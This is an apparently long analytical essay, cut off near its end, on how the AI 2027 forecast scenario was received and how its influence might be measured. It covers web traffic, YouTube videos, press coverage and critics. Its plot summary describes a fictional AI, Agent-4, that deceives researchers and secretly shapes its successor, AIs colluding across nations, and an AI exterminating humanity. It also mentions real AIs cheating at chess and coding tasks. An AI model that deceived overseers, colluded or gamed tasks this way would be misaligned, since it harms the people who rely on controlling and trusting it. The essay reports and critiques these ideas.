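# How the AI 2027 Scenario Was Received by the Media, Policymakers and the AI Industry

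## What AI 2027 is, and what would count as influence

AI 2027 is a forecast about artificial intelligence, written as a story. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published it online on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional American company whose AI systems take over AI research during 2027, leading to superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at every intellectual task. In one of the story's two endings the AI kills humanity, and in the other people keep control of it. The New York Times covered the scenario on the day it appeared, and the US Vice President, JD Vance, reportedly read it. Critics have argued a good deal over whether the forecast is right, but that is a separate question from whether it changed what anyone believed or did, and the evidence of such influence is easy to misread.

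### The authors and their records

Much of the attention came from the reputation of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, which began with a blog post on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) told the history of AI from 2022 to 2026 in advance. He wrote the history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023 as its continuation, and did the same for each later year. He argued that most stories start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas reality runs forwards. He meant to continue until the story reached some final outcome, good or bad.

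The predictions in Kokotajlo's post held up well, though the people who say so most loudly are his collaborators. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger who worked on AI 2027, presented the scenario to his readers at its launch in *Introducing AI 2027* (Alexander, 2025). He joked that Kokotajlo had got everything right, then went through the misses. The post had the United States restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI beating humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. It also predicted a wave of AI-generated propaganda that never came. The team counts as successes the rise of chain-of-thought (models that work through a problem in written steps), the export controls themselves, and training runs costing $100 million. Alexander also placed the post two years before ChatGPT, but the gap was about sixteen months.

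OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022 to work on governance. By Alexander's account, the job limited what he could say in public, and the promised sequel did not appear. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. This could have cost him about $2 million in equity, but he kept the shares in the end. That June, he and other former employees signed an open letter calling for a right to warn the public about AI risks. By 2025, he could speak as a former employee of a leading company who had risked his own money to criticise it.

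Kokotajlo wrote the scenario's content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The AI Futures Project states on its *About Us* page that Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting programme at the policy research institute RAND. Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Dean, a Harvard computer science student, specialised in forecasting chip production. Alexander, whose blogs Slate Star Codex and Astral Codex Ten had given him a large following, rewrote the content in a livelier style. He wrote that he also hoped his "celebrity" would get people to pay attention to Kokotajlo, and compared himself to a Hollywood actor discussing a famine with an aid expert.

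Yoshua Bengio, one of the most eminent researchers in the field, recommended the scenario on its front page, while adding that "nobody has a crystal ball". Others also cited the team's credentials when they retold the story. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, opened its video version by describing the strength of the research team and Kokotajlo's work in 2021.

### The story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) calls the leading American company OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. In 2025 and 2026 AI agents are useful but unreliable, and OpenBrain uses its own for AI research. China is short of chips and gathers its computing power at one giant site. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model. A month later OpenBrain has Agent-3, a better programmer than any human. By September it has Agent-4, and 300,000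 copies make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its makers intended, and it secretly tries to pass those goals on to its successor. Researchers find worrying but inconclusive evidence, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times. A committee of executives and officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind.

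In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which wins the trust of both the company and the government. The American and Chinese AIs make a private deal, robot factories spread across the world, and in mid-2030 the AI releases biological weapons that wipe out humanity.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Outside researchers join the project and prove that Agent-4 has been lying. OpenBrain shuts it down and builds new systems whose reasoning people can read, while the government gives OpenBrain its American rivals' computing power. Superintelligence still arrives in April 2028, under the committee's control. The United States and China avoid war, poverty disappears, and a very small group of people holds power over everyone else.

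### Why 2027: the mode and the median

The authors' confidence in this story falls off along its length. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the part up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because until then they could mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The year in the title needs a similar caution. It is the authors' modal year, the single most likely one. A forecaster's median year is the one by which she thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. The two differ whenever a forecast has a long tail of late dates. An invented forecaster might spread her beliefs about AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people) like this:

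| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 15% | 20% |
| 2028 | 13% | 33% |
| 2029 | 11% | 44% |
| 2030 | 9% | 53% |
| 2031–2035 | 25% (5% a year) | 78% |
| Later or never | 22% | |

Her mode is 2027 because no other year has a higher chance. Her median is 2030, the year in which the running total passes 50%. She can call 2027 the most likely year and still think there is an 80% chance that it will end without AGI.

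Alexander explained at the launch of AI 2027 that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the point at which AI systems start to drastically speed up their own improvement, had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The team kept 2027 because it was still the year he thought most likely, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which leaves roughly one chance in five that events move at least that quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* to the scenario makes the same point. In November 2025 the team added a note about it to the front page to prevent misunderstandings, and it has since revised its dates more than once.

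The pace of events within 2027 was a separate estimate. In the story, AI takes about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task. The authors called this pace roughly their median guess and thought the real one could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

Someone who heard only that experts "predict superintelligence in 2027" could come away more certain than the experts were. That change of mind would still be an effect of the scenario, though not the one its authors wanted.

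### What the authors wanted

AI 2027 states its purpose on the front page: "Our goal is predictive accuracy." It describes the scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation", and a footnote rejects the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy, since the team hopes that none of it happens. The team also hoped to "spark a broad conversation" about where AI is heading, and offered critics $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario.

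AI 2027 mixes forecast and advice more than these statements suggest. An appendix explains that even the slowdown ending is not a roadmap and that the authors endorse few of the choices in either branch, but it also states that slowing down is the better of the two. The AI Futures Project's *Summary* ends with takeaways that readers could easily turn into policy, including that an international race will lead to cutting corners on safety and that whoever fully controls superintelligence could seize total power. AI 2040, the organisation's July 2026 follow-up, was openly intended as advice. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that he presents its central plan as a proposal, not a prediction.

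AI 2027 sets a fairly low bar for influence in its stated aims, because even a furious published rebuttal is a response it asked for. Whether it influenced a government is a much more demanding test, and one it did not set.

### Reach, uptake and influence

Reach, uptake and influence are different outcomes. Reach is the number of people who saw the scenario or something made from it, such as a video. Uptake occurs when a person or institution names, cites or reuses the scenario, whether in praise or in scorn. Influence occurs when a belief or decision would have been different without the scenario. The scenario could reach many people without influencing them, because an audience can enjoy a frightening story and carry on as before. It could also have influence with a small audience if the right person read it.

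Reach and uptake leave countable evidence, but influence depends on what would have happened if the scenario had never appeared, which nobody can observe. All evidence of influence is therefore indirect, though some of it is much better than the rest.

A decision-maker's own account is the best available evidence of influence. An official who says that she read AI 2027, and names the opinion or decision it changed, can compare her views before and after reading it, which outsiders cannot do. Her account may still be unreliable, because politicians like to seem well informed and people forget what they used to think. If she says only that she read it, that is evidence of uptake but not of influence.

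A citation in an official document, such as a committee report or a national strategy, ranks next. It is public and dated, and somebody chose to include it. But staff often add references to a conclusion they have already reached, so a citation shows that the scenario entered the process but not whether it changed the result.

The next kind of evidence is change after exposure, measured for instance with a survey that asks people about AI before and after they read the scenario. An experiment that randomly assigned people to read it would be better evidence about its participants than anybody's recollection, but it ranks lower here because the participants are seldom the people who make the decisions. Designs without random assignment are weaker still, because people who choose to read a long scenario about AI may have been worried already, and a new AI product in the news could cause a shift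 in opinion between two polls.

Similarity of views is the weakest evidence of influence, and it is especially weak for AI 2027. The scenario is a forecast, so some of it should match later events even if nobody in power read it. Kokotajlo's 2021 post correctly anticipated American export controls on chips, but a post on a web forum is not a plausible cause of them. The scenario also took ideas from the people it might have influenced. It drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, role-playing games in which participants act as governments, companies and AI systems. Congressional staff, journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken part in the exercises. If one of them now agrees with the scenario, they may have held that view before it was written.

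A third possibility is that the speaker and AI 2027 drew on the same source. For example, a senator might warn a hearing in June 2025 that America could have "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2027. AI 2027 uses the same phrase to describe OpenBrain in June 2027. But the phrase comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. AI 2027 credits him in a note and quotes him giving the date as "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and almost certainly no later than 2030. He had said all this before AI 2027 came out, so the senator could have taken both the words and the date from him, or from a newspaper that quoted him.

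The match is weak evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 100 politicians speak about AI and 10 of them have come across the scenario. Suppose also that 3 of those 10 use Amodei's phrase, as do 18 of the other 90, who picked it up elsewhere. Only 3 of the 21 who use the phrase then know the scenario, so hearing the senator use it raises the chance that she knows the scenario from 10% to about 14%. If she had mentioned OpenBrain by name, or a 6–4 vote over Agent-4, the chance would be close to 100%, because those details come only from the scenario.

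Even then she would have shown only that the story had reached her. Her earlier speeches would be better evidence of whether it influenced her. If she was already giving the same warning in March 2025, the scenario cannot have been the source, though it may have made her more certain. If she first raised the subject in May, the scenario could have prompted her, but so could Amodei or others who were still talking about it then, and somebody would have to ask her.

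## The website and the videos, and whom they reached

AI 2027 reached the public mainly through its own website and through videos that other people based on it. Nearly all the figures for visitors, page views, likes and hours watched come from the people who built the site or made the videos, and who would like the numbers to be large. The figures mostly count people who opened a page or started a video, including some who left within a minute.

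### The site as a reader finds it

The site opens with a short introduction, Bengio's recommendation and a sentence or two about each author. The story follows on one long page, running from mid-2025 to October 2027, when OpenBrain's committee must decide what to do about Agent-4. The reader then chooses one of two endings. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that they wrote the race ending, marked in red on the site, first and added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

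The website has a panel of statistics in the top right corner that changes as the reader scrolls through the story. Charts and blocks of figures also break up the text. At the end of 2026, for instance, OpenBrain has a yearly revenue of $35 billion, and AI takes up 2.5% of America's power capacity. When Kokotajlo announced AI 2027 on LessWrong, he copied the first half of the text into his post but told people to read it on the website because of the "sliding dashboard". Manuel, who passed the announcement on to the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested sharing the scenario with sceptics and with people new to the subject.

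Longer explanations sit in boxes that a reader can open or ignore. One describes how Chinese spies might steal Agent-2's weights, the huge file of numbers that makes up a trained model. About 25 servers would each leak some 4% of the file, and the active part of the operation would take less than two hours. Another box covers "neuralese", AI 2027's word for AI reasoning in strings of numbers instead of written words, and argues that it could carry far more information. A model that chooses from a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments passes on only log₂(100,000), or about 16.6, bits of information with each fragment. The strings of numbers it uses internally have thousands of entries, so a model that could feed them back to itself might pass on over 1,000 times as much.

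The boxes keep the story moving, but they also hold some of its most important qualifications. In the neuralese box, AI 2027 concedes that the first AIs to automate AI research may still reason in readable English, which would make the story "importantly different and more optimistic". Another box explains why everything after 2026 is much less certain. Someone who reads only the main column learns about the theft, the scheming and the leaked memo but misses many of the doubts.

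Numbered notes and several research supplements give the full reasoning. The supplements cover when AI will match the best human programmers, how quickly it will improve after that and what goals it might have. FutureSearch, an outside forecasting group, supplied independent estimates for some of this work. A box in the September 2027 chapter summarizes the forecast of AI's later progress in four dates, from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to superintelligence in December.

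The authors have kept editing the page. Besides the November 2025 note about the year in the title, they added one in July saying that their dates had moved later, and in December they replaced a graph they had drawn incorrectly. The first million or so visitors came before these changes, so they saw fewer warnings than the page now has.

### Lightcone's share of the credit

Oliver Habryka, Rafe Kennedy and Raymond Arnold of Lightcone Infrastructure, the Berkeley nonprofit that runs LessWrong, built and designed the site, according to the AI Futures Project. Jonas Vollmer, the project's chief operating officer, helped them.

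In a fundraising post at the end of 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure claimed about 30% of the credit for AI 2027's impact and attributed the other 70% to the AI Futures Project and Alexander. It argued that the design and branding had made a huge difference to the scenario's reach and that no other team could have done the job as well. As evidence, it cited the many organisations that had since asked it for similar websites.

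Lightcone had a reason to rate its work highly, since the post asked donors for about $2 million and warned that the organisation would probably close if it raised less than $1.4 million. But the requests from other organisations show that people who publish reports thought the design had worked. It is unclear how many people would have read the same story on a plainer page, because the only versions of AI 2027 without the dashboard are partial copies on forums.

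Some readers doubted that the dashboard did much more than make a good impression. One commenter on Lightcone's post called it an open question whether it "actually helped people think about the content" or mainly told them that the authors were trustworthy professionals. AI 2027 received 949 points and 621 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. One reader there gave up partway through and called the metrics a distraction because they were "entirely fiction", while another liked the design.

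The complaint has some merit, because a 2026 figure extrapolated from a trend looks exactly like a late-2027 figure that depends on several guesses in a row. But the panel also helped people recognise AI 2027. Within weeks somebody had made a clip of an anime girl dancing in front of the panel, and a San Francisco bar played it at an "AGI Readiness Happy Hour".

Lightcone, which built the website, guessed in a post that the attention had done some good, but added that this was "certainly not obvious" and that the scenario's dates were too early. A member of the team wrote in the comments that they did not know whether the effect was positive or negative.

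### How many people visited

The earliest figure comes from Kokotajlo and colleagues, who wrote a few weeks after publication that almost a million people had visited the page. When 80,000 Hours later interviewed Kokotajlo for its podcast, the host also spoke of "something like a million" visitors in the first few weeks and assumed that the total had since grown much higher. Her figure for the first few weeks is very likely the same count, so it doesn't independently confirm theirs.

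According to Lightcone, she was right, and AI 2027 had received more than 9 million views by the end of 2025. A comment below the post reported about 5 million unique users and 10 million page views for AI 2027 in 2025, compared with 4.2 million users and 22 million page views for all of LessWrong. AI 2027 therefore drew slightly more people in nine months than LessWrong did in a year, but its visitors viewed about two pages each, against about five on LessWrong.

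Two pages per person is hard to interpret. Someone could reach that number by reading the main story and one ending, or by opening the front page twice without scrolling down. The "unique users" figure probably also overstates the number of people, because tools that count visitors usually recognise browsers. Someone who started reading on a phone and finished on a laptop may count as two.

Many visits appear to have been short. Similarweb (2025), a company that estimates website traffic, put the average visit in October 2025 at 2 minutes 45 seconds. At 250 words a minute, that is enough time to read about 700 words, roughly the length of the introduction and its notes. The average for LessWrong in the same month was four and a half minutes.

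The average could still be consistent with a large number of serious readers. If 90 of every 100 visitors left after 30 seconds and the other 10 stayed for 23 minutes, the average would be 2 minutes 45 seconds, and 10% of 5 million users would be half a million serious readers. Similarweb also estimated that 49% of visitors left after seeing one page, but the story is on one page until the choice of endings, so that 49% could include people who read for an hour. October was six months after publication, and visitors in April may have stayed longer. The site's owners could publish better figures, such as the share of visitors who reached the choice of endings, but the totals they have released do not include any.

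Even a complete reading would show reach, not influence, since a reader who thought the story was nonsense leaves the same record as one who changed careers because of it.

Lightcone also gave a much larger figure, a "best estimate" that around 100 million people had read or watched something about AI 2027, counting articles, videos and social media posts. It mentioned hundreds of news stories in more than a dozen languages, and two leading YouTube videos with about 9 million and 4 million views. The remaining 87 million or so would have to come from news stories, smaller videos and posts, whose audiences are much harder to measure and overlap a good deal. Someone who read a newspaper article, watched a video and saw a few posts could easily be counted five times. The estimate may be right, but Lightcone did not publish enough for anyone else to check it.

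A commenter on Lightcone's post praised the site for getting people to read. The commenter thought that many people, including powerful ones, form their opinions almost entirely from television, video and conversation, and that some subjects only make sense in long prose. By that standard AI 2027 had mixed success, because its biggest known audiences watched it on YouTube.

### The first videos

YouTube creators took up the scenario within weeks. The host of the channel AI Explained, who goes by Philip, summarised it and then criticised it. He thought AI 2027 underrated China's chances of catching up and the public anger that AI hackers would provoke. He also expected a longer delay between AI doing well on coding tests and being a good programmer. Lifland pointed him to the supplement on timelines in the comments. Philip replied that he had seen it, and that it did not address two of his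 four concerns about that delay. One of them was that specialist companies own some of the data needed for expert performance and would guard it closely.

Philip's video presented objections along with the story, but a host named Wes went through the scenario page by page without giving an opinion. He asked his viewers for theirs and got 575 comments. The host of Doom Debates thought the authors had not gone far enough, but predicted that their work would make it into the history books, if there were any after 2030.

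The BBC World Service made its own version, *AI2027: Is this how AI might destroy humanity?*, which the video team at 80,000 Hours describes as an outlier success for the BBC. The team also says that *AI Made a Movie About Its Own Future*, by the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan, was 8.1 times as successful as her average video. Comparisons with a channel's usual audience are more useful than total views, because a large channel gets many views for almost any video. However, these comparisons come from a competitor's brief summary of the field, and 80,000 Hours gives no view count for the BBC video.

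### "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence"

80,000 Hours made the most popular version, the first long video from its new video team. It announced the video to more than 500,000 newsletter subscribers in July 2025, in *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*. In the post, 80,000 Hours said that the video would cover some criticisms of the scenario, recommended reading the original as well, and hoped that the wider public would "enter the conversation" about fast AI progress.

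The presenter, Aric Floyd, tells the story in order, stopping to explain ideas such as why AI progress might speed up further progress. When the committee meets to decide on Agent-4, he asks viewers to pause the video and think about how they would vote. The video also includes an interview with Kokotajlo and a clip of Vance saying that he had read the paper.

The team expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By December 2025 it had 8.9 million, almost 180 times the top of that range, and in early 2026 80,000 Hours reported that the video had passed 10 million. Viewers had spent 1.4 million hours on it by December. The average viewing time follows from the two December figures:

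1,400,000 hours × 60 ÷ 8,900,000 views ≈ 9.4 minutes

The team's own analytics show that the average view covered 29% of the video. If that was 9.4 minutes, the whole video would last about 32 minutes, so the two figures are roughly consistent. (The announcement gave the length as 40 minutes, but the podcast that replayed the soundtrack finished it within 36, including the host's introduction.) At 34 minutes each, the 1.4 million hours watched would amount to about 2.5 million complete viewings, but only if nobody else had watched any of it, so the number of people who saw the whole video must be a good deal lower.

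The video cost about $160,000. Around $50,000 was direct spending, and the rest is the team's valuation of some 450 hours of staff time. The total comes to about 11 cents for each hour watched, which 80,000 Hours considers cheap next to its other programmes. It was much less sure what an hour of watching is worth. Viewers are less likely than readers of its website to be the people it wants to reach, and they probably engage less deeply, but they are also less likely to have found the organisation in some other way. It estimated that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website, so the equivalent of one reading hour cost between 34 cents and $34. It says even $34 would be at the lower end of what it considers worth paying.

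### What the producers know about the audience

80,000 Hours says it lacks good data on who watched the video and whether it changed anyone's behaviour. It wanted viewers to act on what they had learned but wasn't sure how. A commenter who works on animal charities asked what the team was evaluating for, since making a beautiful product that millions of people see is not the same as changing "the path we're on". The team agreed, replying that it had not settled on a measure of success and that this was its biggest open question. When it released its next long video, in early 2026, it said it had tried harder to make the next steps clear and had built a new web page to help.

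Feedback on the video was mostly positive. About 97% of those who rated it liked it, and roughly 197,000 people subscribed to the channel. Bengio liked the video, and the musician Jacob Collier's channel subscribed. Viewers complained in the comments about the contest between the United States and China, speculation, fear-mongering, and too much faith in a technology that some of them considered a mere "prediction tool". Some guessed that Floyd was AI-generated.

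In the feedback, someone who was interviewing "important people" told the team that AI 2027 was the one thing that had cut through to them. If several senior officials had independently named the scenario, that would be strong evidence that it had reached influential people. But 80,000 Hours names neither the interviewer nor the people interviewed, and it isn't clear whether the remark was about the video or the website.

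### Did the story form cause the reach?

The producers give more than a dozen reasons for their success. One is that AI 2027 is a story, so viewers feel compelled to keep watching. Others include Floyd's charm, the newsletter, and the skill of Phoebe Brooks, the producer and editor, who came from film. The team had aimed for something closer to a news explainer, and calls the cinematic look a lucky accident. It also says the unglamorous task of testing different titles and thumbnails on YouTube's audience after the launch was crucial.

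Few of these explanations are easy to test, but the team made a second long video in the same year, which allows a rough comparison. It was about how Elon Musk's chatbot Grok came to call itself "MechaHitler", and it had the same presenter, equally polished production and a slightly larger budget.

| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
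| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the video viewed | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |

The MechaHitler video got less than a third as many views as the AI 2027 video, even though it could draw on the subscribers the first one had brought in. It had three months less to collect views, but 80,000 Hours says that interest in both had tailed off by December. The team's storytelling skill was therefore not enough to produce the AI 2027 video's 8.9 million views, and something particular to that video must have made up much of the difference. It may have been the subject, or the sense of discovering a new channel. The team also thinks that the ending carried more emotional weight and that people were more willing to share the video, though only 4% of its traffic came from outside YouTube.

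The figures for how long people watched also give little support to the theory that the story form held people's attention. If it did, viewers should have watched an unusually large part of the AI 2027 video. They watched 29% of it on average, compared with 23.3% and 34.8% for the organisation's videos of its explanatory articles on AI and biosecurity. This is weak evidence either way, because the videos differ in length and people tend to finish a smaller share of a long one.

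The BBC and Yoganathan, whose channels were very different from Floyd's, also did unusually well with AI 2027. Like the MechaHitler comparison, this suggests that the material had an appeal that did not depend on Floyd or on the lighting. However, creators whose AI 2027 videos flopped had no reason to say so, and nobody seems to have counted them. The successes also don't show that people were drawn to AI 2027 because it was a story, since it also had a date in its title, a famous forecaster and the end of the human race. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* was a story too, and became his most popular blog post, but it did not bring him nearly as large an audience in 2021.

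The narrative form of AI 2027 probably mattered most because it made the scenario easy to adapt. A journalist or a YouTuber can retell a plot with a theft, a whistleblower and a close vote, and can stop at the vote to ask the audience what it would do. A supplement full of probability distributions is much harder to film. On this view, the story mattered more for giving dozens of people with their own audiences material to adapt than for holding each viewer's attention.

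80,000 Hours links to a critique of the video by Matt Reardon and summarises it as mostly a complaint that the video does not make an argument, which he thought the MechaHitler video did better. The complaint is partly fair, though Floyd does give reasons for some parts of the story. He explains that companies don't specify an AI's goals directly but train it on how it behaves, so an AI that seems well behaved may only be pretending, much as a job applicant may claim to love the company when he just wants to get paid. He also cites real cases of AI systems that cheated at chess or on coding tasks. These are reasons to think that something like Agent-4 could exist, but the video relies more on the story's momentum and on Kokotajlo's reputation for being "very early and very right" to support the claim that it is likely to exist soon.

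80,000 Hours nearly agreed with this in early 2026. Looking back at its first two videos, the team felt that it had been "circling around the central message" and wanted to make a full argument for worrying about loss of control over AI at least once. Its third long video was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that makes that argument directly.

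The omission is more serious because viewers watched for an average of nine and a half minutes. Floyd says in roughly the first minute that the scenario predicts human extinction unless people make different choices, but his main explanation of how an AI comes to have the wrong goals arrives about halfway through. At an ordinary speaking pace, somebody who watched for the average time would have reached the end of 2026 in the story, with protests in the streets and the stock market soaring. That person would have heard the conclusion and the forecaster's credentials but not most of the reasons.

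## Press and podcast coverage in the United States, Europe and China

Journalists and podcast hosts questioned AI 2027's authors about objections that most of the video makers had left out. Between April and October 2025, American writers treated the scenario as a forecast, as science fiction and as a marketing campaign, sometimes in the same article. Several doubted its dates but still thought people should take it seriously. Much of the early coverage in China avoided the scenario's rivalry between China and the United States.

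### The New York Times on launch day

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, visited Kokotajlo and Lifland at their office the week before publication, and the New York Times ran his column on 3 April. The Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted it as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Roose called the scenario "rigorously researched science fiction" and said its plot points were the authors' best guesses about the future. He also sought a critical view from Ali Farhadi, the chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research lab in Seattle. Farhadi said he was all for forecasts, but this one did not seem to rest on scientific evidence or on how AI was really developing.

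Farhadi did not say in the column which step of the story he thought was wrong, but Roose was more specific about his own doubts. Although Roose agreed that powerful AI was coming soon, he wasn't convinced that an AI with superhuman coding skills would automatically pick up the other skills it needed for general intelligence. He also distrusted forecasts of smooth upward progress and warned that a dramatic story can leave out duller outcomes, such as AI behaving well and causing little trouble. He still thought this kind of forecasting was worth doing, because if powerful AI is close, people will have to start imagining some very strange futures.

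The column also made the AI 2027 team sound more confident than it was. Kokotajlo told Roose that the team predicted AI "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". A week later he gave only a 50% chance that even the first milestone, an AI that can do the job of the best programmers, would arrive by the end of 2027. Superintelligence comes several steps after that. Some of the later confusion about how sure the team was therefore started with Kokotajlo.

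### Hard Fork

Kokotajlo gave the 50% figure on 11 April on Hard Fork, the New York Times podcast that Roose hosts with Casey Newton (*Big Tech's Tariff Chaos + A.I. 2027 + Llama Drama*, 2025). The hosts told listeners that AI 2027 was science fiction, though one of them bet that a good number of its events would come true by 2027.

Roose called around for reactions, and one prominent AI researcher said he had thought the scenario was an April Fool's joke. Kokotajlo replied that such people should write their own scenario, and that they would either have to assume AI progress stalls or end up with something just as outlandish. This is a good reply to anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years but finds the story silly. It is weaker against people who expect progress to stall, and Kokotajlo granted that their position was reasonable, though he did not think a stall was the most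 likely outcome.

The most substantial objection came from David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in an email that Roose read out. Autor thought that language models were a very powerful version of one part of human thinking, and that strengthening this part would not supply the other parts. He wrote that he did not believe "swimming faster and faster allows you to fly". Kokotajlo said he agreed. In the scenario, the superhuman coder is not yet AGI, and OpenBrain changes its methods several times before it reaches superintelligence.

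Autor and Kokotajlo still disagreed about speed. Autor expected humanity to reach AGI eventually. Kokotajlo expected AI coders, and then AI researchers, to find the missing parts within months, because in the scenario they make progress on algorithms about 25 times faster than people would. The company's stock of computer chips grows no faster than before, so the whole gain has to come from better ideas and better use of the chips. A reader who accepts the 25-fold speedup can accept the scenario's pace, but Autor's argument gives a reason to doubt that speedup, since working faster is of little use to researchers who are looking in the wrong place.

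Roose also raised a criticism from Saffron Huang, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who had argued on X that a vivid account of disaster could help bring it about. Kokotajlo said the team had worried about this from the first day. He pointed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for years that AI could kill everyone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had thanked Yudkowsky for getting people interested in AGI. Kokotajlo called publication a gamble, but he thought the alternative of keeping quiet and hoping that the right people made the right decisions in private was doomed.

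### Fiction, and whose marketing?

Brian Chau reviewed AI 2027 on 10 April for City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute. He called it a "marketing project" of the AI safety community and compared the story to confessions from a psychiatric ward. Chau argued that the authors wanted to convince the public that disaster was inevitable so that governments would require licences for AI developers and limit computing power. He cited an estimate by the economist Will Rinehart that complying with existing AI regulation costs between $4 billion and $177 billion.

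Chau based his argument that AI progress was slowing on the work of the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson assumes that a machine needs a certain amount of computing power to do each task, and that these amounts follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. When computing power grows exponentially, its logarithm rises at a steady rate, so machines master few new tasks at first, many as they pass the middle of the curve, and fewer again in the far tail. Chau thought that AI might be entering this last phase.

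In Hanson's picture, progress accelerates until the middle of the curve and slows only after it. Chau mentioned "preliminary evidence" that AI had passed that point but did not say what it was. He also did not address the scenario's main mechanism, in which AI systems take over the research and improve the tools much faster than people could. He quoted nobody who defended the forecast.

Chau's evidence for the political motive was that AI safety advocates had spent heavily on campaign donations, influenced President Biden's executive order on AI and backed a failed Californian bill. All of this happened before AI 2027 appeared, so although it shows what some of the scenario's supporters wanted from governments, it can't show that the scenario helped them get it.

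Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, thought the scenario would help its opponents. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, written soon after Vice President Vance said he had read the scenario, Marcus called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and said its graphs, citations and clickable charts made a thriller look like research. Unlike Chau, he approved of its aim. He wanted American legislation on AI risk and thought people needed to be shaken out of their passivity.

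Marcus objected first to the chain of events. The story needs one unlikely thing after another, he argued, and the authors never multiplied the chances together. He did it for them with numbers he considered generous. If the story depends on eight independent developments, and each has a 5% chance, then the chance that all eight happen is

0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004

or about 1 in 26 billion, which he called indistinguishable from zero. He said he was vastly more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

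This number depends heavily on Marcus's simplifying assumption that the eight developments are independent. In the story, each one makes the next more likely. If the first has a 5% chance, and each of the others has a 60% chance once the ones before it have happened, the chance of all eight is 0.05 × 0.6⁷, or about 1 in 700. That is still small, but it is millions of times larger than his estimate.

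Kokotajlo told the writer Jasmine Sun, in *forecasts vs. fiction* (Sun, 2025), that every added claim makes a scenario less likely and that the probability of "literally this scenario" was extremely small, though he thought it would still resemble what happened. Marcus wavered on what would follow if one step failed, writing in one place that the timeline would slip and in another that the whole scenario would fall apart. If the timeline only slipped, there would still be a disaster to prepare for.

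Marcus's other main objection, which does not depend on the arithmetic, was that AI 2027 never explains how anyone builds Agent-2 and its successors. Agent-2 improves by training on synthetic data, which AI systems generate for other AI systems to learn from. This works well for mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. Nobody can check an answer about what would happen if India and Pakistan fought a war with drones, so he saw no reason to expect the same gains on such questions. He also noted that the story switches from engineering to politics at awkward moments, so that readers learn about Agent-3 by reading that the President has been briefed on it.

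He did praise the research supplement on coding as thoughtful, but pointed out that only one of its three forecasters (one of which was a team) gave at least a 50% chance of superhuman coding by 2027. In his view, the supplement showed that it could happen by then, but the main text read as though it would.

Kokotajlo responded to the charge of writing science fiction by telling Sun that most fiction writers want to entertain or to prove a point, whereas his team had tried to work out what would happen. Five people had spent more than half a year on the scenario, compared with about two months of half-time work on his 2021 post. This answers the suggestion that the team had made things up to frighten people, but not Marcus's main complaint about missing steps, since an honest guess can also have missing steps.

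Marcus ended by arguing that AI 2027 would speed up the race it warned about. AI companies want investors to believe that AGI is near, he argued, and now an independent group had told investors the same thing. The plot about China would also encourage hawks in both the United States and China to give the companies more money and power. He would have preferred a story about an international research effort on AI safety, like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

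Kokotajlo told Sun that he worried about this too, and expected companies to use the scenario in pitches to investors and as an excuse for cutting corners on safety. But he thought they would find another excuse without AI 2027, and that it made little difference to their fundraising or behaviour. He compared keeping silent to refusing to mention a cliff for fear the bus driver would speed up. Neither Chau nor Marcus pointed to a regulation or an investment that resulted from the scenario, though it was probably too early to find many.

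### Interviews for different audiences

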